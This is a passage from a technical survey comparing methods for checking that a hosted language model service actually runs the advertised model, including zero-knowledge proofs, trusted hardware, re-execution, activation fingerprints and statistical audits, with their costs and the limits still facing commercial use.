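| 0.5 (default) | 105 | 315 |
| 0.3 | 205 | 615 |
| 0.2 | 327 | 981 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 |

Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. In another mode, the client or an auditor supplies the random number after the provider has committed. This limits the provider's retries, so Song uses only 51 samples per pool, with a weaker target of a one-in-a-million chance that cheating succeeds at least once in about a billion attempts.

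Bad work can pass if its share of the total is below the threshold. Song states that at the default setting a provider may skip just under half the computation in a pool, or replace just under half the tokens, in every reply. In practice, the checks are stricter than this guarantee, because a single bad sample makes the proof fail. If 10% of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, though a provider that can retry with little effort might still succeed. If only 1% is bad, the provider passes on the first attempt about a third of the time.

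In Song's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, substituting another model or using 4-bit weights made all of the computation count as bad, far above the default threshold. But a provider that skipped half the layers and recorded zeros in their place saved 38% of the computation, and only 0.011% counted as bad, because zero times any weight is zero. Song closed this loophole by also counting an operation as bad if the steps that feed into it, up to a fixed depth, are bad.

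A deeper version of the same trick is still possible. Song estimates that it could save about 70% of the computation for a prompt while only about 4% counts as bad, but excludes it from the guarantee as too exotic. Its effect on the quality of replies is unknown. The provider can also ignore earlier tokens that receive very little attention, because doing so changes the result by less than a rounding error. For a 32,768-token text on Qwen3-4B, this could save at most 52% to 55% of the computation, or 33% to 37% if the server records an extra number for each attention calculation. These limits assume the provider somehow knows in advance which tokens to ignore.

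Small errors can matter even when every operation stays within its limit. Lim and Yong cite a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations in each layer steer a network's final result.

Song has made complete proofs with the full number of samples only for Qwen3-0.6B. A proof with 315 samples for a 152-token text took 65 minutes on a consumer GPU. A newer prover took 9.5 minutes with 153 samples on a larger GPU, but its security analysis is incomplete. For Qwen3-4B, Song used only six samples. The test on a 30-billion-weight model covered individual matrix calculations with public weights, and did not connect them to the server's reply.

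Even with sampling, the 9.5-minute proof took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. That ratio is higher than FlashProve's 72 to 94 for full proofs of a much larger model, although the baselines differ. To keep the total computation for proving close to that for inference, Song proposes proving only about 1% of replies. The provider would commit to every reply, but most clients would never receive a proof.

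## How do trusted hardware, re-execution and statistical tests compare?

Nearly every client can check a provider with far less computation than a proof of inference takes. These methods depend on things a proof doesn't need, such as an honest chip maker, a copy of the weights or a second provider. Those that need the least computation also miss small or occasional substitutions.

### Trusted execution environments

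In TDX, Intel's version of a TEE, the processor shields a virtual machine from the rest of the computer, hashes its software and signs the hashes. According to *PAL*M* (2026), an Nvidia H100 measures its own boot code, its firmware and whether its confidential computing mode is on, and the virtual machine must get a signed statement of these measurements before it relies on the GPU. The client compares the signed hashes with those of the software it expects.

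The hashes must also cover the weights to show which model answered. The measured program could, for example, hash the weights as it loads them and stop if they don't match the public commitment. The client never sees the weights, so this works for closed-weight models. The provider can keep its usual floating-point software, and the same measurement can cover a safety filter or a hidden system prompt. But the client can't learn anything from a hash of unknown software, so the provider has to let others inspect its serving code.

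The overhead of trusted hardware can be small. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 with and without the protection. Throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second (2.9%) with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15% with a single request. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, report a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200, but 30% to 40% with standard serving software that hasn't been tuned for confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss of throughput, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

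In return, the client has to trust the chip maker's design and the secrecy of its signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root of the signing keys from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. Anyone with such a key could sign a false statement about what a server is running.

Intel and AMD also exclude some physical attacks from their guarantees. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that researchers have broken these protections by tampering with a computer's memory connections, using equipment costing less than $1,000. This is a serious gap for hosted models, because the machine may belong to the provider the client wants to check. The signed statement also doesn't include the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* proposes adding a second signature, from a cloud company, to show that the machine is in that company's data center.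 This helps if the model's provider rents its servers, but if the provider owns the data center, the client still has to trust the provider.

### Running the model again

Anyone who holds the weights can rerun a request and compare the results. The comparison is exact for an integer model. Ordinary floating-point models are harder to check because rounding varies with the server's load. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt through a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different replies.

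One solution is to remove the variation with special routines that make the result independent of how many requests the server handles together. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for an early set of these routines, while DeepSeek reports a minimal loss for the ones it wrote for its V4 models. Cankaya's own method does not change the serving software. The provider only has to state its configuration once and record one extra number, the batch size, for each forward pass.

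Cankaya's emulator reproduced a full forward pass of Qwen3 4B on ordinary processors, so the auditor doesn't need the same chips as the provider. When the auditor requires an exact match, a single wrong bit shows that the provider's account of the computation is false. If the auditor tolerates small differences, a provider could hide messages in the choice of tokens or run unreported work alongside the reported requests.

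### Asking two providers

A client who can't run the model can send the same request to two providers. If the replies differ, somebody has to decide which is right. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapt a method called refereed delegation, which lets the client settle the dispute with little computation:

1. Each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed forward pass.
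2. The client finds the first operation on which the two lists differ. Suppose the providers agree on everything up to operation 412, including its inputs, but report different outputs for it.
3. The client obtains the inputs of operation 412, recalculates that operation alone and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

The last step takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the whole model. The client is certain to get the right result if at least one provider is honest. If both cheat in the same way, there is no dispute and the client accepts a false reply. Two companies that rent the same data center could also suffer the same fault.

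Honest providers must get identical results, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions on every chip. On an A100 GPU, it made inference with Llama-8B take 98% longer. With two providers, each reply therefore takes about four times as much computing as usual. The figure would be higher for a commercial service, because RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and most servers use 16 bits or fewer. RepOps also supports only one GPU per provider. Even so, four times the usual computing is far less than a proof requires. The method suits open-weight models, which many companies can host. The developer of a closed model would have to give its weights to a second company.

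### Fingerprints of the computation

A verifier can allow for rounding differences between servers instead of requiring them to agree exactly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), developed at the company Prime Intellect, has the provider save a small sample of the model's activations. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the last layer's activations and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. Rounding affects large values least. The fingerprints for a 500-token reply take up about 4 kilobytes, compared with 18.8 megabytes for a FlashProve proof.

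The verifier runs the model once over the finished text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint. It rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent (the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size) or if the remaining digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software differed in at most 28 exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests and added only 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider.

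Some changes to a model are too small for this method to detect reliably. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point inference, and they expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect. Karvonen and colleagues made the fingerprints more sensitive by compressing all the activations with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between them. Their version separated a 4-bit model from the genuine one almost perfectly after two tokens.

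Fingerprints also don't show which model wrote the text. A provider could generate the reply with a small model, then run the larger, advertised model over the finished text to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of cheating, since the provider still has to run the large model. But they also note that a GPU often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so cheating could still save money.

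Their second method, Token-DiFR, solves this problem by replaying the random draws. Common serving software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the client and provider agree on a seed, the verifier can recreate the noise and see which token the provider should have picked. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "river" and 7.29 for "stream", and the provider chose "stream". Rounding could explain a difference of 0.02. If the total for "stream" were only 4.8, a different model or setting would be more likely.

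More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the verifier's exactly. By averaging the gaps, Token-DiFR detected a 4-bit model almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but it needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a server storing its attention data in 8 bits. The test was weaker when the honest servers used a mixture of GPU types. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it then could not reliably detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it could when the verifier's equipment matched the provider's.

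The provider does no extra work for Token-DiFR, and clients can already use it on any open-weight service that offers greedy decoding. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights can run the check. Developers can also use it to find bugs that change which tokens a server picks without causing an obvious failure. With modest samples from Llama 3.1 8B, it could detect a simulated bug that chose a random token from the top 32 1% of the time.

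Verifiers can also check only some of the work. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model that Prime Intellect trained with the help of computers it did not control. These computers generated training text, and validators used TOPLOC to check it up to 100 times as fast as it was generated. Validators could check random batches, with rewards for valid ones and penalties for invalid ones.

### Testing the replies alone

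Statistical tests need nothing from the provider except its ordinary replies. The test that Gao and colleagues used in their audits measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they match. It then calculates

D = S(genuine, genuine) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(genuine, endpoint)

where S is the average similarity of replies from the two named sources. Suppose two genuine replies match in 30 of 50 positions on average, as do two replies from the endpoint, but a genuine reply and one from the endpoint match in only 24. Then D is 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester can mix up the two sets of replies, divide them at random and calculate D again. If fewer than 5% of a thousand random divisions give a value of 12 or more, the endpoint fails.

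The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. It detected every swap between different model families, even in a harder version that compares characters instead of tokens.

The test becomes much weaker if the provider substitutes only some replies. If a share q comes from another model, the true value of D is only q² times what it would be under full substitution. At 20% substitution, D falls to 4% of its full value, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many replies. At 5%, the factor is 400, so a test that needed 250 replies would need about 100,000. Cai and colleagues confirmed this weakness by mixing replies from an 8-bit model with genuine ones. When 20% of the replies came from the 8-bit model, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest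 provider. An audit with proofs needs only 59 replies for a 95% chance of exposing a 5% substitution rate.

The rank-based test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* uses fewer queries. The client sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the service once and to a local copy of the model 100 times. It uses the local copy to score how unusual the tokens in each reply are, then ranks the service's reply among the 100 local replies to the same prompt. If the models are the same, these ranks should be spread evenly from first to last.

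In simulations where the share of substituted replies ranged from none to all, this test detected 4-bit versions of three models 39% to 64% of the time on average. It detected 8-bit versions 5% to 13% of the time, and false alarms alone would produce about 5%. Trained classifiers do no better. Both methods miss subtle changes to a model because its replies barely change. Classifiers can usually tell different models apart by style, but Cai and colleagues found that the classifiers were right only about half the time when comparing a model with its own 8-bit version.

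A failed test may have a trivial cause. Gao and colleagues' test flagged one company's Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each reply. When the researchers restored it, the detection rate fell to 21%. Wording may matter less than actions for programs that act on a user's behalf. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to the tools a model chooses.

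Most of these tests need a copy of the genuine model. With a closed model, a client can only compare a reseller's replies with those from the developer's official service, or a service's current replies with its earlier ones.

### Hiding the test inside a private request

A provider that can't read a request can't tell which parts of it are a test. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea with secure multi-party computation, in which several servers jointly run a model on data none of them can read. The client hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and arranges the model's attention so they don't affect the reply. A trusted party has already calculated the correct outputs for many such triples, so the client only has to look up the right answer. Even one step of fine-tuning changed these outputs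 far more than rounding did.

This check alone would let a server skip part of the prompt. If it left out one token at random from a 128-token prompt with three test tokens, the omitted token would be an ordinary one 98% of the time. In a second protocol, the client therefore also marks the remaining tokens with one of 100 noise patterns and tries to recover the pattern from the output. A server that skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing the pattern.

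The second protocol took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B, compared with 369.7 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same type of GPU. Pal and colleagues describe it as about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method. But zkLLM dates from 2024, and by Solberg's measure proving has become about fifty times faster since then, so the newest proofs are probably faster than this protocol. The protocol can also reject an honest server, because the client recovers the noise pattern correctly about 99% of the time. If that rate applied independently to each of 128 tokens, an honest server would pass on all of them only 28% of the time.

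*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a newer protocol that splits the work between two servers. It reports speeds 11 to 14 times those of SIGMA, the system that Pal and colleagues built on. Neither server does more work than ordinary inference requires. The client checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the client needs 179 megabytes of local storage, compared with 140 gigabytes for the model itself.

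Both designs are for models with public weights and assume that the servers don't collude. They also keep the prompt secret from the servers, unlike an ordinary proof of inference.

### Which check suits which client

In the table, the verifier is whoever does the check, and "later" means an outsider could check a particular reply after it was sent.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Verifier needs the weights? | Suits closed-weight models? | Overhead | Can a third party check later? |
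|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Chip maker, and whoever can touch the machine | No | Yes | 1–3% if well configured | Yes, if the signing key is still secret |
| Refereed delegation | At least one of the providers | Only for a disputed operation | Only if several companies hold the weights | About 4 times ordinary inference | Only by repeating the work |
| Bit-exact re-execution | Whoever reruns the model | Yes | Only through an auditor | One recorded number per pass, plus the rerun | Yes, with the weights and records |
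| TOPLOC and DiFR | Whoever reruns the model | Yes | Only through an auditor | Almost none for the provider, plus the rerun | Yes, with the weights and records |
| Tests on replies | Source of the genuine replies | Usually | Only against an official or earlier service | None for the provider; under $1 per audit | No |
| Private computation | Servers that don't collude | No | No | From two ordinary inferences to many times more | No |
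| Proof of inference | Nobody, if the checking software is sound | No | Yes, with zero knowledge | About 40 to 95 times ordinary inference | Yes |

A statistical test is a good first check for a client who wants to know whether a cheap reseller is serving the advertised open-weight model, because it costs little and doesn't need the reseller's cooperation. If the service offers greedy decoding or lets the client set the seed, Token-DiFR is a better choice because it can detect smaller changes.

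For most businesses that use a closed model, a TEE is the sensible option. It covers every reply with little overhead, and it adds little risk for a company that already trusts its provider not to tamper with the hardware. Refereed delegation suits marketplaces where many unknown hosts offer the same open model. Someone who wants to ask a confidential question from a phone could use Gupta, Katz and Miers's protocol, if two independent companies offered it.

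Proofs of inference are needlessly expensive for an open-weight model when the client, or an auditor the client trusts, can run it. Rerunning Sable's integer model costs about a fiftieth as much as proving its reply, and it checks just as exactly whether the model produced that reply. The proof is worth the extra money only to people who can't run the model themselves and don't want to rely on someone else to do it.

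No other method matches zkSNARKs when the weights are secret and the person checking trusts neither the provider nor its hardware. As Solberg points out, only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check a reply at any later time without the weights. A court, a foreign regulator or a competing developer might need to do this. The closest alternative is to rerun the model at a monitored site. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which deals with agreements between rival states, rejects relying on any single maker's trusted chips. It proposes recording commitments to all the work in a data center and repeating random samples on isolated computers inside it, with zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement if they become practical. The weights would stay in the building, but both sides would have to monitor the site and inspect the equipment.

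## What separates the prototypes from a commercial service?

A commercial language model service accepts long documents, keeps its weights and instructions secret, uses outside tools and starts replying within seconds. Published proof systems handle some of these features separately, but none yet combines them for a large model.

### Long texts

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Sable has proved texts of up to 16,384 tokens, and Attestable's limit is about the same. Attestable was tested with Gemma 4 31B, and noze points out that Google lists that model's context window as 256K (about 262,000) tokens, roughly 16 times Attestable's limit. A client who gives such a model a long contract or a large software project can't get a proof of the reply from any of these systems.

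The main obstacle is attention, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. One attention head makes about 34 million comparisons for four separate texts of 4,096 tokens, but about 134 million for a single text of 16,384 tokens. Solberg's prover took 253 seconds for the four texts, with 431 billion lookups, and 398 seconds for the long one, with 720 billion.

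These two timings and the 92.5 seconds for a single 4,096-token text fit the formula

T(n) = 39 + 41.5n + 12n²

where T is the proving time in seconds and n is the length of the text in units of 4,096 tokens. The first term covers work that several texts can share, mainly on the weights. The second covers steps that treat each token separately, and the third covers attention. For four separate texts, the formula gives 39 + 4 × (41.5 + 12) = 253 seconds.

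| Tokens in one text | Proving time | Share due to attention |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 92.5 s (measured) | 13% |
| 16,384 | 398 s (measured) | 48% |
| 32,768 | 19 minutes (projected) | 67% |
| 131,072 | 3.8 hours (projected) | 90% |
| 262,144 | 14 hours (projected) | 95% |

The projections are rough, because a formula with three coefficients will fit any three timings. They also assume enough memory, but Sable's GPU ran out at 32,768 tokens. The longest proof in the table would cost about $36 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Sable's integer attention works for up to about a million tokens, so proving texts too long for that GPU mainly requires a prover that uses less memory or spreads the work over several GPUs.

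Longer text also slows attention in ordinary inference, so the overhead doesn't necessarily grow with length. Sable's overhead fell from 50 to 41 between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. Waiting time and memory are therefore the more serious limits. Song reports a change to FlashProve-Next that makes its attention circuit grow more than 100 times more slowly with text length, but that design checks only a sample of the work.

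### Keeping the weights secret through repeated use

The provider of a closed-weight model needs its weights to stay secret even from someone who collects every proof it issues. Sable's proofs would not ensure this, because each one reveals another random sample of the encoded weights.

The Reed–Solomon code that exposes altered weights also lets a client reconstruct missing ones. If four weights are encoded as eight values, any four of those values are enough to calculate the weights. Sable encodes a column of 2²³ (about 8.4 million) weights as 2²⁴ values, arranged in 2²² groups of four. A client that has half of the groups can calculate the whole column.

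Each proof opens 153 random groups. Later proofs increasingly repeat groups that the client already has, so after T proofs it can expect to hold a share of

1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

This share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs (2²² × ln 2 / 153). At 4,096 tokens each, these would total about 2.7 terabytes and cost about $1,200 to make, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large model. Clients could also pool their proofs, so a service that issued 10,000 a day would in effect publish its weights within two days.

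A hiding commitment prevents this by mixing random numbers into the encoding. Suppose a provider hides the weight 5 in the polynomial 5 + 3X + 2X², where 3 and 2 are random. A client that sees the values at X = 1 and X = 2, which are 10 and 19, learns nothing about the weight, because every possible weight fits those values with some choice of random numbers. A third value, 32 at X = 3, would reveal the weight. The provider must therefore choose the amount of randomness when it makes the commitment, and that amount limits how many values it can safely open.

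FlashProve's limit of 688,127 batches presumably arises in the same way, with each batch using up some of the randomness. At 24 requests per batch, the commitment covers about 16.5 million requests. A single H100 would take nearly five years to prove that many, but a service that proved a million requests a day would reach the limit in 17 days.

The provider can then make a new commitment in about 39 minutes. But it has a different public value, so earlier audits and evaluation attestations don't apply to it. The provider would have to repeat them or prove that both commitments contain the same weights. Song's design has no such limit.

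Commercial providers may also want to keep a model's architecture secret. Song aims to hide the number of layers, their width and whether the model is a mixture of experts. The current design reveals the rough dimensions of dense models and does not yet hide the type of architecture. The size and arrival time of a proof must also not depend on these secrets.

### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

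A client can check a Sable proof only if it sees every token that the model read. A service with a hidden system prompt or hidden reasoning therefore needs to prove a different statement:

(h, y) = F(W, s, x, r)

Here s is the hidden system prompt, h is the hidden reasoning, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The provider publishes commitments to W and s. It then proves that it knows values of W, s and h that match the commitments and make the equation true.

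The model writes new reasoning for each request, so the provider can't commit to it in advance. Instead, the proof must check every hidden reasoning token by the same rule as the visible tokens. Otherwise the provider could have a cheaper model write the reasoning, or insert its own text.

The proof must also show that the client's request appears in the hidden input, complete and in the right place. In Song's design, the public commitment covers the templates used to assemble this input. The system divides the input into labeled segments, such as ordinary text, tool results and control markers, and converts each into tokens separately. Only a control segment can produce the special tokens that separate instructions from user text, so a client can't forge them by typing similar text.

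The public part of the statement includes the usage figures that the service already reports. If these figures include a count of reasoning tokens, the client can check the charge for those tokens without seeing the reasoning itself.

In a conversation, later replies may depend on earlier hidden reasoning. Each reply in Song's design therefore comes with a short value that commits to the state of the conversation, and the next proof must start from that state. This stops the provider from secretly dropping earlier turns.

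A commitment to a system prompt doesn't reveal the prompt's text. A provider could use the prompt to instruct the model to recommend the provider's own products, and the proofs would still be valid. Clients can see when the commitment changes, but they need an auditor to read the prompt and tell them whether it is acceptable.

A commercial service must also keep each client's prompts secret from other clients. To check one of Sable's batched proofs, the verifier needs every prompt and reply in the batch. Solberg therefore limits a batch to one client's requests, unless the verifier is an auditor entitled to see the whole batch. The prompts in a batch must also all be the same length, and so must the replies, which is rare in ordinary traffic. FlashProve instead issues a separate proof for each request.

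### Agents and their tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and reading the results. If the provider runs the tools, it can cheat without changing the model. Suppose a client asks for the cheapest flight and the provider removes a $300 flight from the search results. The genuine model will recommend the cheapest one left, at $400, and an ordinary proof of inference will still be valid.

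*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the model's calls and the tool calls together. For each tool result, the provider adds either a zkTLS proof, which shows that a particular website sent the data over an encrypted connection, or a zkVM proof, which shows that a particular program produced the result. The main proof links these results to the text that the model read. In the flight example, the provider would have to prove that the travel site had sent the shortened list.

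The system proves the whole transcript, including the model's text and the tool results from every step, in a single forward pass. Its rounding scheme depends only on the weights, so it works for any input, and an honest prover can always produce a proof.

For a 512-token GPT-2 transcript, zkAgent took 0.40 seconds per token to produce a proof, or about three and a half minutes in total, and 0.42 seconds to check it. Wang and colleagues report that proving is 767 times faster than with zkGPT, whose proofs would take 4,361 seconds to check. Much of the gain probably comes from making one proof for the whole transcript instead of one for every token. DeepProve, which also proves a finished text as a whole, takes about 0.34 seconds per token for GPT-2, though the hardware may differ. The main advance in zkAgent is therefore the link to the tools. On a real coding-assistant task, proving took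 99.74 seconds and checking took 0.28 seconds.

Commercial agents use far larger models than GPT-2. They also run into the limits on text length, because every tool result makes the transcript longer. When a transcript gets too long, the agent's software may replace the older parts with a summary. The model then no longer reads one continuous text, so the provider would need separate proofs for the text before and after the summary, and another for the summary itself.

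### Delay, memory and serving software

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) measured zkGPT on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating a 64-token response took 94.55 milliseconds, but proving it took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Using more than 16 threads didn't help, because the threads spent their time waiting for data from memory. Going from 64 to 256 tokens raised the prover's peak memory use from 240.5 to 532.4 gigabytes.

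Their own system splits the proof by layer, as NanoZK does, and also by position in the text. With GPT-2, proving the parts in parallel was up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT, and proving them one after another used up to 8.1 times less memory. On a single machine, a provider would have to trade speed against memory. Even with the full speedup, proving would be more than 200 times slower than generating the text.

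Providers therefore have to generate proofs after they send the replies. This suits audits, billing disputes and research papers, where an hour's delay hardly matters.

A proof that arrives after the reply is much less suitable when someone acts on the reply immediately. If an agent took 50 steps and waited 92.5 seconds for a proof before each one, the proofs would add 77 minutes. If it didn't wait, a failed proof might reveal a forged instruction only after the agent had deleted a file or sent a payment.

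A provider that proves its replies later also has to keep records. If it serves an exact integer model, it needs to keep only the text, the settings and the client's random number, because the prover can recompute everything else. FlashProve-Next has to record the floating-point values themselves. For a 4,096-token text, just one set of 16-bit activations per layer of Qwen2.5-32B would take up 2.7 gigabytes. If an auditor chose later which replies to check, the provider would have to keep such records for every reply until the auditor chose.

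Commercial servers also save computation by storing and reusing the results of processing a system prompt that many requests share. Sable's prover processes the full text for every proof, so its overhead relative to such a server would be higher. Song's design supports this reuse and works with the standard serving program vLLM, but its first version doesn't let clients choose sampling settings.

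### How close is practical use?

Developers and researchers describe the state of the technology very differently. Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling its work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Progress has been fast. Anthropic says the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes that many in about nine seconds when batching, although by default it certifies only one token per request.

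Attestable made a much stronger claim when it announced $20 million in funding in August 2026. According to noze, the company wrote in its launch post that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible, then added, "We solved it." In its technical post, the company called the same work "alpha results". The limit on text length alone rules out many commercial uses, but the system could still be practical for ordinary short requests if outsiders confirm its speed and security. For companies that need evidence for an auditor now, noze recommends trusted hardware if its known gaps are acceptable.

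Solberg makes a narrower claim for Sable, describing its output as an auditor's proof for open-weight models. The summary of *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years, and cites a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois on recent gains in speed.

Researchers who plan for agreements between governments tend to put re-execution first. The near-term verification plan that relies on monitored data centers treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible later replacement. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* recommends focusing research on three measures, none of which is a cryptographic proof: reliable tests of how chips use their computing power and memory, frequent memory wipes, and very accurate recomputation of outputs. The essay covers what governments could add to existing data centers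 at short notice, and treats it as uncertain whether even these measures would be ready.

Several measurements would help decide between these positions:

- The time and memory needed to prove a complete reply to a 256K-token prompt, using a large model and hiding its weights. If this took minutes on affordable hardware, Attestable's claim would be much more convincing. If it took hours, Anthropic's description would fit better.
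- The delay for the slowest 1% of proofs on a busy server. This matters more for live use than the average speed of a full batch.
- The share of honest replies that the provider fails to prove when the service uses hidden prompts, tools and stored results. If failures were common, clients could not treat a missing proof as a sign of cheating.
- The cost of catching the same set of deliberate faults by proofs and by re-execution, including the cost of guarding the site where re-execution takes place. Proofs could be the cheaper choice even at 40 times the cost of inference if the alternative required permanent inspectors and specially secured computers.
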